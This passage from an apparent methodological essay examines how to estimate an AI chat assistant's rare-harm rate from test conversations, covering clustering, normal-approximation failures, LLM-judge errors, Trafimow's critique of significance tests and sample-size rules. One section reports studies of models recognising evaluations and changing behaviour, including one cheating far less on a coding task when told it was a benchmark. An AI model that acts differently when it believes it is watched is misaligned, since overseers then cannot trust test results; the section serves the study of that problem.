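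On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. The formula above then implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, close to the 0.3 in the example.

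The correlation can also be much stronger or much weaker. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. The correlation between variants was about 0.74. The score on a test of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only 0.037.

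In families of 10, a correlation of 0.74 would mean that the 5,000 conversations provide as much information as about 650 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.037 would raise that to about 3,750. Neither correlation can be applied to the chat assistant, because these benchmarks measure success at common tasks, not rare harms. Qiu also found that the correlation differed between AI systems on the same tasks. The company would have to measure the correlation for its own assistant, and two harmful cases provide almost no information about it.

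Repeated answers to the same prompt are also related to each other. Miller recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging them, which reduces the part of the variance that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. But treating all the answers as independent would overstate the sample size.

### Normal approximations when cases are few

Many evaluators compute a 95% interval for a rate p from n cases as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent cases is approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends the formula for evaluations with many questions.

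Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many evaluations are too small to rely on the central limit theorem. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with a known true accuracy. The theorem's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, which implies complete certainty. In simulations with related questions, Miller's clustered standard errors did not solve the problem in small samples. Only a Bayesian method that explicitly modelled the groups of related questions worked at every size.

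The approximation also fails for the chat assistant's 5,000 conversations, although the paper's full title warns only about tests with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". For a rare harm, its accuracy depends on the number of harmful cases, and there are only two. The formula gives an interval from −0.15 to 0.95 in 1,000. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is below the threshold, so the assistant would appear to pass. The exact binomial interval, from about 0.05 to 1.4 in 1,000, includes the threshold.

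The error can easily make a dangerous system look safer than it is. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the normal interval would fall entirely below that value whenever testers found two cases or fewer, which would happen in about one test in eight. A valid 95% interval with equal error on each side would fall entirely below the true rate in at most one test in 40.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval (an improved approximation for proportions) or a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Both are about as easy to compute as the normal interval, so evaluators have little reason to keep using the normal one for rare harms. Neither corrects for clustering unless the evaluator adds clustering to the model.

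### Errors in scoring

Reading 5,000 medical conversations takes doctors a long time, so companies often use another language model as a judge. Such a judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that it marks as harmful, and its sensitivity is the share of harmful ones that it catches. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the effect on measured accuracy, which has the same form for a harm rate:

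reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that the assistant's true harm rate is 0.04%, and that the judge catches every harmful conversation but has a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The reported rate would be 0.04% + 0.2% × 99.96%, or about 0.24%, which is six times the true rate and more than twice the threshold. In 5,000 conversations, the judge would mark about 12 as harmful, and 10 of those would be false alarms. The assistant would fail even under a presumption of safety, which allows up to 9 cases. An assistant that never caused harm would have a reported rate of 0.2%, still twice the threshold.

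A false-alarm rate of 0.2% may be too low. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 judges, some of them the same model in different modes, had false-alarm rates from 3% to 90% on harmless conversations between people and AI companions. Medical conversations may be easier to judge and newer models may do better, but even a 3% rate would produce about 150 false alarms in 5,000 conversations.

In principle the company can solve the equation for the true rate:

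true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects accuracy in this way, using error rates estimated from a set of answers labelled by people. For a rare harm, that set would have to be very large. If doctors label 1,000 conversations as harmless and the judge marks two of them as harmful, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%. Subtracting those values from 0.24% gives estimates of the true rate that range from 0.22% to below zero. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take nearly 800,000 labelled conversations.

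Doctors could read only the 12 conversations that the judge marked, which would take much less work. This would remove the false alarms but would not find the cases the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of the harmful conversations, two confirmed cases point to a true rate of about 0.8 in 1,000, twice the reported rate. To measure how many cases the judge misses, doctors would have to find harmful conversations without its help, which could mean reading thousands of conversations for each harmful one.

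The judge's error rates can also change with the system it is judging. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions and measured its quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. The judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Fiedler also found that a correction based on the judge's error rates for one model's answers could reverse which of two models appeared better. A company that measures its judge's error rates on an old version of the chat assistant therefore cannot assume that the same rates apply to the new version.

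Wrong answer keys cause similar errors. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes grading mistakes in a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent that confidently and correctly solved a task could count as overconfident because the official answer was wrong. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents they tested scored better at predicting their own success.

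### Systems that recognise tests

A system might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), research from 2025 found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use better than chance, though less well than people. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 24 of 37 openly available models did better than chance.

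Models seem to be recognising tests more often. In Anthropic's audits of its model Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour. That effect matters more for a deployment decision than how often recognition occurs, because a model that recognised every test but behaved the same way would not bias the results.

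The evidence on the effect is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier research in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. A small experiment found a much larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a sentence to a programming task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence added, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while its predecessor cheated in 53%, down from 57%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work.

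If the chat assistant's harm rate fell by the same proportion in tests, a test rate of 0.4 in 1,000 would mean about 1.9 in 1,000 in use. But the bias can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in a direction that depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. A developer therefore cannot add a safety margin in one direction unless it has measured the direction of the bias for its own system and tests.

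Test results can also lack independence if the model recognizes the test. Kaur points out that a model might adopt a single strategy for a whole test once it infers that it is being tested. All the results would then depend on that one inference, and thousands more cases could add little information about what the model does elsewhere.

### Which departures modelling can repair

Statistical modelling can correct for clustering if the testers record which family each conversation belongs to and the test contains many families. With few families, the test results do not contain enough information to do this. In Qiu's study, one standard method estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of tasks. The method's 95% intervals never contained the true score when all 40 programming tasks came from a single software project, because there was only one group to resample. Qiu produced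 intervals that contained the true score about 95% of the time by taking the correlation from other AI systems' earlier results on the same benchmark.

Weighting can correct the mix of cases if the company knows how common each kind is in use and the test includes enough of every kind. Qiu's tests on SWE-bench Verified gave each eligible project an equal chance of selection, although some projects have far more tasks than others. This biased the scores by 3 to 4 percentage points, and adjusting for task difficulty removed most of the bias. But when all 40 tasks had to come from one project, nine of the 12 projects were too small to be chosen, so the tests contained none of their tasks and no weighting could correct for the gap. Similarly, if no tester leaves out a symptom, the company cannot learn from the test conversations how the assistant responds when users do.

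To account for scoring errors, the company needs human labels for conversations with the system under test. If the assistant recognizes tests, the company needs different conversations, because a statistical model of the test results cannot remove a bias that affects all of them. These conversations can come from real use or from tests that the assistant cannot distinguish from real use, such as the replayed conversations that Williams and colleagues use.

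An outsider can check very little of this from the statement "2 harmful cases in 5,000 conversations". *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish the test questions, conditions, responses and scores for each item whenever the law and ethics allow. For the chat assistant, such a record could show whether both harmful cases came from the same family, how many conversations left out symptoms, and whether a doctor agreed with the judge. It would not show whether the assistant behaves the same way with its users.

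## Does a false sampling assumption invalidate a significance test?

The company testing the chat assistant cannot claim that its 5,000 conversations are a random, independent sample of real use. It could correct for what it can measure and run a significance test anyway. The psychologist David Trafimow argues this would be a mistake because a test that relies on a false assumption shows nothing about the claim it was meant to test. If he is right, no developer should base a release on a significance test unless every assumption behind it is true.

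### Trafimow's argument

Trafimow (2024), in *Distinguishing Between Models and Hypotheses*, writes H for the hypothesis under test and A for all the additional assumptions used to calculate a p-value. Together they form a statistical model, M = H + A. If a developer compares two versions of the chat assistant, H might be that they are equally harmful, and A would include random and independent sampling.

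1. Researchers calculate a p-value on the assumption that the whole of M is true, and not just H.
2. A is false. Researchers hardly ever sample at random from the population they write about, and A contains many other doubtful assumptions.
3. If A is false, then M is false whether or not H is true.
4. Rejecting M is therefore no reason to reject H, since A alone could be at fault.

Trafimow makes this claim about every study in psychology. He challenges defenders of significance tests to name one study in management, marketing or psychology whose assumptions were all demonstrably true. He argues that M can be false even if H is true, just as a house can be ugly even if a painting inside it is not. He also sees no point in testing M itself, because everyone already knows it is false, so a researcher learns nothing new by rejecting it and makes a mistake by failing to reject it.

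Trafimow argues that it is not enough for A to be close to the truth, because a p-value does not measure how wrong M is. A tiny departure from M can produce a small p-value, and a large departure can fail to produce one. He adds that even if we knew for certain that A was nearly true, a small p-value might still come from the remaining error in A. To rule that out, we would have to know that A was exactly true.

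Trafimow is more lenient about estimates than about tests, because a slightly wrong model of rainfall can still give a reasonably good estimate of how much rain fell. He writes that slight wrongness "is not fatal whereas it is fatal for NHST" (null hypothesis significance testing). He therefore recommends replacing tests with estimates whose precision the researcher specifies in advance, a method he calls the a priori procedure.

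Few statisticians deny that a p-value depends on the whole model. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, says that it always refers to a fully idealised world and never to the hypothesis in isolation. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects only to the idea that a test of a hypothesis also tests the model's other assumptions. In *Is it impossible to commit Type I errors in statistical significance tests* (2020), she compares a p-value to a score on a mathematics exam, which presupposes that the student did not cheat but does not test for cheating. A p-value likewise presupposes the assumptions without testing them, and a false assumption can make it too high as easily as too low.

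Trafimow replied in the comments with a polling example. Suppose H is that half of Americans favour the Democrats over the Republicans, and a sample skewed towards Democrats gives a p-value of 0.00000001. It would be wrong to reject H on that basis, whether the pollster tested the assumption of random sampling or presupposed it. The example is sound, and Mayo accepts that a serious violation of the assumptions makes a p-value meaningless. They disagree about whether A has to be false, and whether a small violation does as much damage as a large one.

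### Samples that satisfy the assumption by design

On random sampling, Trafimow cites Berk and Freedman's *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2001), a critique of research on crime and punishment. Researchers in that field often use whatever data are at hand, such as data on the women in one domestic violence shelter, and calculate as if they had sampled at random from a larger population. If no real population fits, they may imagine one. Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". Their objection also applies to the "super-population" of benchmark questions that Miller asks evaluators to imagine.

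Berk and Freedman also show that a plausible kind of dependence between observations can make the usual standard error much too small. They imagine a probation officer who has a 50% chance of citing an offender for a violation if the previous contact led to a citation, and a 10% chance if it did not. With 17 citations in 100 contacts, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038 for the citation rate, but the correct value is 0.058. A test at the 5% level that uses the smaller value would reject a true hypothesis about 20% of the time. If the officer instead takes a cue from one of the last four cases, chosen at random, the correct value is 0.062, and a researcher would be unlikely to notice the dependence in the data. An AI tester who follows each harmful answer with similar prompts could create the same kind of dependence.

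This criticism applies to confidence intervals as well as significance tests. In the probation example, a 95% interval based on the usual formula would contain the true rate only about 80% of the time. Berk and Freedman also point out that a standard error measures sampling variability but not bias.

Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling*, ask which ways of collecting data permit these calculations.

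| Design | Can researchers use p-values and standard errors? |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Yes |
| Stratified sample (random cases from every group) | Yes, with a smaller standard error |
| Cluster sample (random groups, then random cases within them) | Yes, usually with a larger standard error |
| Convenience sample | Only if they can correct for how cases entered the sample |
| Whole population | No, because there is no sampling error to measure |

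Researchers can correct a convenience sample by weighting, as with the test conversations that leave out symptoms, but only if they know which factors determined selection into the sample. If an unrecorded factor affected selection, or if a whole group is missing, Hirschauer and colleagues advise researchers to describe their data and leave out p-values and standard errors.

AI developers can sometimes draw the random samples that social scientists cannot. Berk and Freedman estimate that a truly random sample of the US population would cost several billion dollars, because it would first require a census. A company that already runs an earlier version of its assistant has something like a census in its usage logs, and a simple program can draw 5,000 conversations from them at random. These draws are also nearly independent. Many logged conversations may resemble one another, but choosing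 one has almost no effect on which is chosen next, so the company does not need to estimate how strongly similar conversations are correlated.

Such a sample leaves out users who do not allow the company to analyse their conversations and people who will start using the assistant after the release. Replaying an old conversation also cannot show how the user would have reacted to the new version's answers. Sampling from logs makes A true for past conversations, but the company still has to judge how much future ones will differ.

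To find out which of two versions is more harmful, the company can instead assign users to the versions at random. Mayo quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher as saying that randomisation is enough to guarantee the validity of a significance test. Trafimow objects that random assignment samples from the possible ways of dividing up the participants, not from a population of people. That is true, and it limits how widely the result applies, as in the Swedish mammography trial. But if H is a claim about the participants themselves, a false assumption about where they came from does not undermine the test. Random assignment does not help to show that one assistant's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that does not involve comparing groups.

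Berk and Freedman also mention a case in which the test works even though A is strictly false. The textbook formula for an experiment assumes two independent samples, but the two groups depend on each other, since a person assigned to one cannot be in the other. Conventional tests of whether the treatment has any effect still often come close to the correct p-value. A tester therefore needs to know which false assumptions invalidate a test.

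### How false is too false

Hennig (2022) answers Trafimow with error rates in *Testing in models that are not true*. His example is a t-test, a standard test of an average, with 50 observations and a nominal significance level of 5%. The test assumes independent observations from a normal distribution. Rounding the data to one decimal place makes this assumption strictly false, but the test still rejects a true hypothesis 5% of the time. The rate is 6% with strongly skewed data and 44% if every pair of observations has a correlation of 0.1.

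Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of 50 observations gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. This correlation can't be detected in the data, because it is equivalent to a random shift that all the observations share. An AI system that settles on one strategy for a whole test could cause such a shift.

Spanos (2021), replying to Hennig, insists that the assumptions have to hold and that researchers can check them. The second claim seems too optimistic for sampling assumptions. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) argues that there are always conceivable models that would cause trouble but that the data cannot distinguish from the assumed one.

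Mayo accepts a test based on a false model if the error probabilities that the researcher reports are close to the actual ones. To show that they are, the researcher has to give a limit on how wrong the sampling assumption can be, not just say that it is nearly true.

Such a limit also answers Trafimow's point about the demon. He requires A to be exactly true, but A could be the assumption that the choice of test cases shifts the measured difference between two systems by at most half a percentage point. This is weaker than assuming perfectly random sampling, and it can be exactly true. Trafimow accepts that a hypothesis that specifies a range can be true, and the same should apply to an assumption. If the weaker assumption holds and the data would still be very improbable under H, they count against H.

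Trafimow argues similarly that small falsities in a model could easily account for a tiny effect but not for an enormous one. His example is Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment to detect the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. They measured a very small effect. Physicists recognised that minor faults in the apparatus, such as a slight change in temperature, could have produced it, and eventually took the result as evidence against the ether. When a researcher reanalysed the data in 1993, the effect was statistically significant, so a test of "no effect at all" would have led to the wrong conclusion. The physicists did better because they compared the effect with the error that the apparatus might have caused, a comparison that researchers can also make with a significance test.

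### A bias of half a percentage point

Suppose that an old and a new AI system each cause harm in 10% of uses. The test set contains slightly too few of the cases that the new system handles badly, so the new system's expected harm rate in the test is 9.5%, while the old system's is 10%. All the other assumptions hold. With n test cases for each system, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

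√[(0.095 × 0.905 + 0.10 × 0.90)/n]

With 1,000 cases per system this is 1.33 percentage points, so the bias of 0.5 points equals 0.38 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equality if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If Z is a standard normal variable, the probability of that is

P(Z > 1.96 − 0.38) + P(Z < −1.96 − 0.38) ≈ 0.057 + 0.010, or about 7%

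With 100,000 cases per system, the standard error falls to 0.133 points and the same bias equals 3.77 standard errors. The test then has about a 96% chance of rejecting equality, even though the two systems are equally harmful.

| Cases per system | Test rejects equality | 95% interval misses the true difference | Typical error of the estimate (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7% | 7% | 1.4 points |
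| 10,000 | 22% | 22% | 0.7 points |
| 100,000 | 96% | 96% | 0.5 points |

The table supports part of Trafimow's argument. As the number of cases grows, the test of equality gets worse, while the estimate gets better until it levels off about half a point from the truth. Trafimow says that researchers who want to avoid rejecting a true hypothesis would therefore have to keep their samples small, which makes their estimates poor.

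A stricter significance level does not solve the problem. At the 0.1% level, the test would still reject equality 68% of the time with 100,000 cases per system, and almost always with a million. *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (Naimi, 2026) makes the same point about a trial of tofacitinib, a drug for an arthritic disease of the spine. Patients rated their own improvement, and side effects could have revealed to them that they were not taking the placebo. Naimi argues that the drug's serious risks justified a stricter significance level, but that no level could have removed the effect of the patients' expectations. Comparing the drug with an established one that carries similar risks might have reduced that effect.

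The 95% interval in the table fails exactly as often as the test, because it leaves out zero whenever the test rejects equality. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) concludes more generally that all the problems of p-values carry over to confidence intervals. Mayo used this connection to argue against Trafimow that if a model that is not exactly true made tests worthless, it would make confidence levels worthless too.

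Trafimow would choose the sample size in advance and interpret the estimate directly, without relying on confidence intervals. But the choice of sample size depends on the same sampling assumption. With 77,000 cases per system, the estimate would be within 0.3 points of the true difference about 95% of the time if there were no bias, but only about 9% of the time with the half-point bias.

The estimate seems more robust than the test because people usually need it to be only approximately right. A bias of half a point hardly matters to someone who wants to know roughly how far apart two systems are. But if the question is whether they are exactly equal, any bias gives the wrong answer once the sample is large enough.

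In the discussion of Mayo's post, Giles Hooker takes Trafimow's point to be that a nearly true model gives a nearly true estimate, but a verdict of "reject" or "do not reject" cannot be nearly right. This is true of a single verdict, but the test's error rate changes gradually with the bias. If the bias were 0.05 points instead of 0.5, a test with 100,000 cases per system would reject equality about 7% of the time. Whether a bias is small depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows, so a bias that is negligible with 1,000 cases may matter with 100,000.

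### Tests and intervals that allow for bias

Let θ be the true difference between the harm rates of the new and the old system, β the bias of the test set and e the sampling error. The observed difference is then

d = θ + β + e

A developer who does not know β but has good reason to believe that it lies between −b and b can still correct both the test and the interval.

Suppose the developer will accept the new system only if its harm rate is less than 2 percentage points above the old one's. The null hypothesis is then that θ is at least 2 points. If the limit on the bias, b, is 0.5 points, a true difference of 2 points could look like 1.5 in the test. The developer therefore subtracts b from the 2-point margin and tests whether the difference in the test is below 1.5 points. A new system that is 2 points worse will then pass at most 5% of the time, whatever the number of cases. Without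 the adjustment, and with the full bias in its favour, it would pass 10% of the time with 1,000 cases per system and 98% of the time with 100,000.

The adjustment makes it harder for good systems to pass. If the two systems are equally harmful and the test set happens to be unbiased, the developer needs about 5,000 cases per system for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 2,800 when testing against the full margin. If the bias could be as large as the margin, a new system that is only as good as the old one would not reliably pass, however many cases the developer used.

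For the interval, the developer adds the limit on the bias to each side:

d ± (1.96 × standard error + b)

This interval misses the true difference θ only if β + e exceeds 1.96 standard errors plus b in absolute value. Since β contributes at most b, the sampling error e alone would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors. That happens 5% of the time, so the interval contains θ at least 95% of the time. In the example with 100,000 cases per system, the interval extends 0.76 points on each side instead of 0.26, and it misses θ about 2.5% of the time instead of 96%.

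*On the role of the design phase in a linear regression* (2025) proposes a similar interval for regression models and suggests reporting how the interval changes with the assumed error in the model. Readers can then find the smallest error that would reverse a rejection, which the paper calls the "m-value". In the example, with an observed difference of 0.5 points and 100,000 cases per system, a bias of 0.24 points would be enough to reverse the rejection of equality. This figure is useful to a board because people who disagree about the size of the bias can each compare it with their own estimate.

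The same method works for a single harm rate. Suppose the company can show that the chat assistant's harm rate is at most 0.3 in 1,000 higher in use than in tests. To meet the threshold of 1 in 1,000, it has to show that the rate in tests is below 0.7 in 1,000. With 5,000 conversations and a 5% significance level, it could show this only if testers found no harmful cases. They found 2, so the assistant fails the test. The estimate needs the same correction, since an observed rate of 0.4 in 1,000 in tests might mean a rate of 0.7 in 1,000 in use.

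### Rules for action and severe tests

Trafimow directs much of his criticism at the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who defends tests in the tradition of Neyman and Egon Pearson. On this view, a test is a rule for when to act as if H were true or false, and it limits how often people who follow it act wrongly. It does not reveal whether H is true. In *p values*, Lakens recommends such rules for sciences that want to make claims without making too many incorrect ones.

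Trafimow replies that the limit applies to wrong rejections of M, not of H. He adds that the decision to act should depend on much more than a p-value, including the losses from a mistake and the quality of the research. Someone who followed the latest significant or non-significant result would keep changing course. He also objects that acting as if H were true after a non-significant result amounts to accepting the null hypothesis, which statisticians warn against. *Statistical significance and its critics* notes that Neyman used "accept" only as shorthand for "do not reject".

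The objection about M and H is the serious one. In the example with 100,000 cases per system, a rule with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 96%. Calling the test a rule for action does not help, because the main reason to use such a rule is its low error rate. If the developer subtracts a correct limit on the bias from the margin, the nominal error rate does apply to H. Lakens would probably welcome a margin. Lakens (2024), in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, criticises a proposal to judge without statistical criteria whether a difference is large enough to matter, and says the right way to judge this is with a test.

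Mayo defends tests as a way to probe a claim for errors. Rubin (2025) summarises her idea of a severe test as one that a hypothesis passes but would very probably have failed, or passed less well, if it were false. With the biased test set and 100,000 cases per system, the claim that the two systems differ does not pass severely, because the test would support it 96% of the time even if the systems were equally harmful. The claim that the new system is less than 2 points worse can pass severely if the developer tests it against the reduced margin.

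Severity also depends on how hard the testers looked for flaws in their data. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML* (2025), Mayo holds that a claim is unwarranted if people have done little or nothing to find its flaws. By this standard, a company that has never compared its test conversations with real ones has not tested its assistant severely, even if its p-value is very small.

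Trafimow's argument therefore works against tests of an exact value, such as a difference of zero, when the sampling is biased and the sample is large. It fails against a test whose margin allows for the bias, and it gives no reason to trust an estimate that ignores the bias. *Statistical Model Validation* (Spanos, 2023) argues that a misspecified model also affects Bayesian and nonparametric methods, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by switching to them.

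The limit on the bias is hard to justify, because more test cases of the same kind would not show how large the bias is. A company could get evidence by comparing earlier versions' harm rates in tests with their harm rates in use, or by having doctors review a random sample of logged conversations. Without such evidence, it does not know how far its estimate of 0.4 in 1,000 may be from the harm rate in use, whether or not it runs a significance test.

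## Estimation with a stated tolerance

The a priori procedure, Trafimow's alternative to significance tests, calculates how many conversations a company has to run to meet a stated tolerance. Trafimow and MacDonald chose the name because the researcher does all the statistical inference before collecting data.

### From the tolerance to the sample size

The researcher first chooses f, the largest acceptable distance between the sample average and the population average in standard deviations, and the probability of getting that close. If n observations are random and independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of their average is σ/√n. A normally distributed average falls within z standard errors of the true value with the chosen probability, where z is 1.96 for 95%. The researcher therefore needs

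z × σ/√n ≤ f × σ

The standard deviation cancels, so the smallest sufficient sample is

n = (z/f)²

With f = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, (1.96/0.1)² is 384.2, so the researcher needs 385 cases. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

Standard deviations are a convenient unit for psychological scales, but they don't work for rare harms. A harm rate p is the average of outcomes scored 0 or 1, which have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). At a rate of 1 in 1,000 this is about 0.032, so 0.1 standard deviations is 0.0032, more than three times the rate itself. Testers who ran 385 conversations with an assistant at this rate would find no harmful case 68% of the time. If the rate were 4 in 1,000, four times the limit, they would still find none in 21% of tests, and their estimate of zero would be within 0.1 standard deviations of the true rate.

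The company should instead state an absolute tolerance t, in the same unit as the threshold. The formula becomes

n = z² × p(1 − p)/t²

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 15,400 conversations to estimate it to within 0.5 in 1,000, which is half the threshold. An exact binomial calculation gives a 96% chance that the estimate will be that close, so the normal approximation is good enough for planning. With the 5,000 conversations in the example, the tolerance is about 0.9 in 1,000, almost as large as the threshold.

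The standard deviation no longer cancels, so the company has to guess the rate before planning the test. The threshold is a sensible guess, because a lower true rate would make the estimate more precise than planned. At a rate of 2 in 1,000, the company would need 30,700 conversations for the same tolerance.

Two common complications increase the required sample. First, the formula assumes that conversations are independent. If they have the design effect of 3.7 from the earlier example of conversation families, the sample rises from 15,400 to 57,000. Second, a developer who tracks 20 harms may want a 95% chance that all 20 estimates are within tolerance. Trafimow and MacDonald handle several averages by raising the probability for each one, in this case to the twentieth root of 0.95, or 99.7%. This increases z to about 3.02 and the sample from 15,400 to about 36,000 independent conversations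 for each harm.

Trafimow opposes fixed cut-offs for closeness because he fears journals would apply them as mechanically as p < 0.05. A company that has to release or withhold an assistant still needs a cut-off. With a tolerance of 0.5 in 1,000, it could release the assistant only if the estimate is at most 0.5 in 1,000, or at most 7 cases in 15,400. An assistant with a true rate at the threshold of 1 in 1,000 would then pass 1.4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.4 in 1,000 would pass 72% of the time.

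### Power analysis and intervals after the fact

Power analysis also yields a sample size before testing, but it aims for a good chance of a significant result. Trafimow objects that this sample size depends on how large an effect the researcher expects. If researchers expect an average to differ from zero by 0.8 standard deviations, they need only 13 participants for an 80% chance of a significant result. An estimate from so few participants is imprecise, with a 95% chance of being within 0.54 standard deviations of the true average.

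That warning is fair to someone who wants to know the size of an effect, but a deployment decision benefits from a sample size that depends on how far the system is from the threshold. If the assistant's true rate is 0.1 in 1,000, a significance test that presumes harm has a 92% chance of clearing the assistant after 4,750 conversations. If the rate is 0.9 in 1,000, the test needs about 600,000 conversations for an 80% chance. A tolerance of 0.5 in 1,000 requires 15,400 conversations in both cases, which is more than the first needs and far too few for the second.

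Trafimow's objections to confidence intervals are weaker. He points out that people misread the intervals and use them as significance tests, and that their width mixes the effects of sample size, measurement error and differences between people. The width also varies by chance. With 1,000 normally distributed observations, a 95% interval has about a 74% chance of being within 2.5% of its ideal width. But an error of a few percent in the width hardly matters, and the intervals still contain the true value 95% of the time.

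Trafimow's procedure also gives the same kind of guarantee as a confidence interval. If an estimate has a 95% chance of falling within 0.5 in 1,000 of the true rate, then an interval that extends 0.5 in 1,000 on each side of the estimate has 95% coverage. But the researcher fixes the width in advance, and for a harm rate that width can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the testers run 15,400 conversations and find 40 harmful cases, or 2.6 in 1,000. At that rate, the sample gives a tolerance of about 0.8 in 1,000, and the testers could not have known this before collecting the data. The company therefore needs an interval after the test as well as a tolerance before it. Stating the tolerance in advance still prevents the company from relaxing its standard after seeing an inconvenient result.

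### Tolerance limits and the 95/95 rule

Engineers use the term "tolerance limit" to mean a value, computed from a sample, that at least a stated share of all outcomes should stay below. It bounds individual outcomes, such as the temperature that nuclear fuel reaches in an accident, whereas a tolerance of 0.5 in 1,000 limits the error in an estimated rate.

Reactor analysts simulate an accident many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and use the highest temperature from any run as the upper limit. The reactor passes if that temperature is below the legal maximum. The underlying formula comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), one of several papers that apply the formula, the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

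The 95/95 rule requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes are below the limit. Let q be the temperature that 95% of runs stay below.

1. A single run stays below q with probability 0.95.
2. All of n independent runs stay below q with probability 0.95ⁿ.
3. The highest of the n temperatures is too low to serve as the limit only if all the runs stay below q.
4. The analyst therefore needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05. With 58 runs it is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.048, so 59 runs are enough.

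This works whatever the shape of the distribution of temperatures, but it is crude. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* objects that analysts who repeat the procedure may well get a higher limit. The chance is one half, since the highest temperature is equally likely to be in either set of 59 runs. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) instead proposes a sign test based on the number of runs that exceed the legal maximum. The test is a variant of the exact binomial interval. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that the limit tends to be well above the temperature it is meant to estimate. On average, 98.3% of outcomes are below the highest of 59 runs.

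An AI developer who reused the figure of 59 would test far too few conversations. If testers found no harm in 59 conversations, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 5%, which is 50 times the chat assistant's threshold of 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that at least 99.9% of conversations are harmless, they would need to find no harm in 2,995 conversations.

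The 59 runs are a random, independent sample of what the simulation can produce, because a computer draws them. The real reactor may behave differently, and more runs of the same simulation would not reveal the difference.

### Why a larger sample does not remove bias

Sample-size formulas limit sampling error but don't account for the error that comes from differences between test and deployment. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random.

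Consider a population of N conversations. Let G be 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, and let R be 1 if the conversation is in the sample and 0 if it is not. The sample contains a share s = n/N of the population. Its average is the population average of R × G divided by s. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by s. The standard deviation of R is √(s(1 − s)), so the covariance equals ρ × √(s(1 − s)) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between R and G, and σ is the standard deviation of G. Dividing by s gives

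sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − s)/s) × σ

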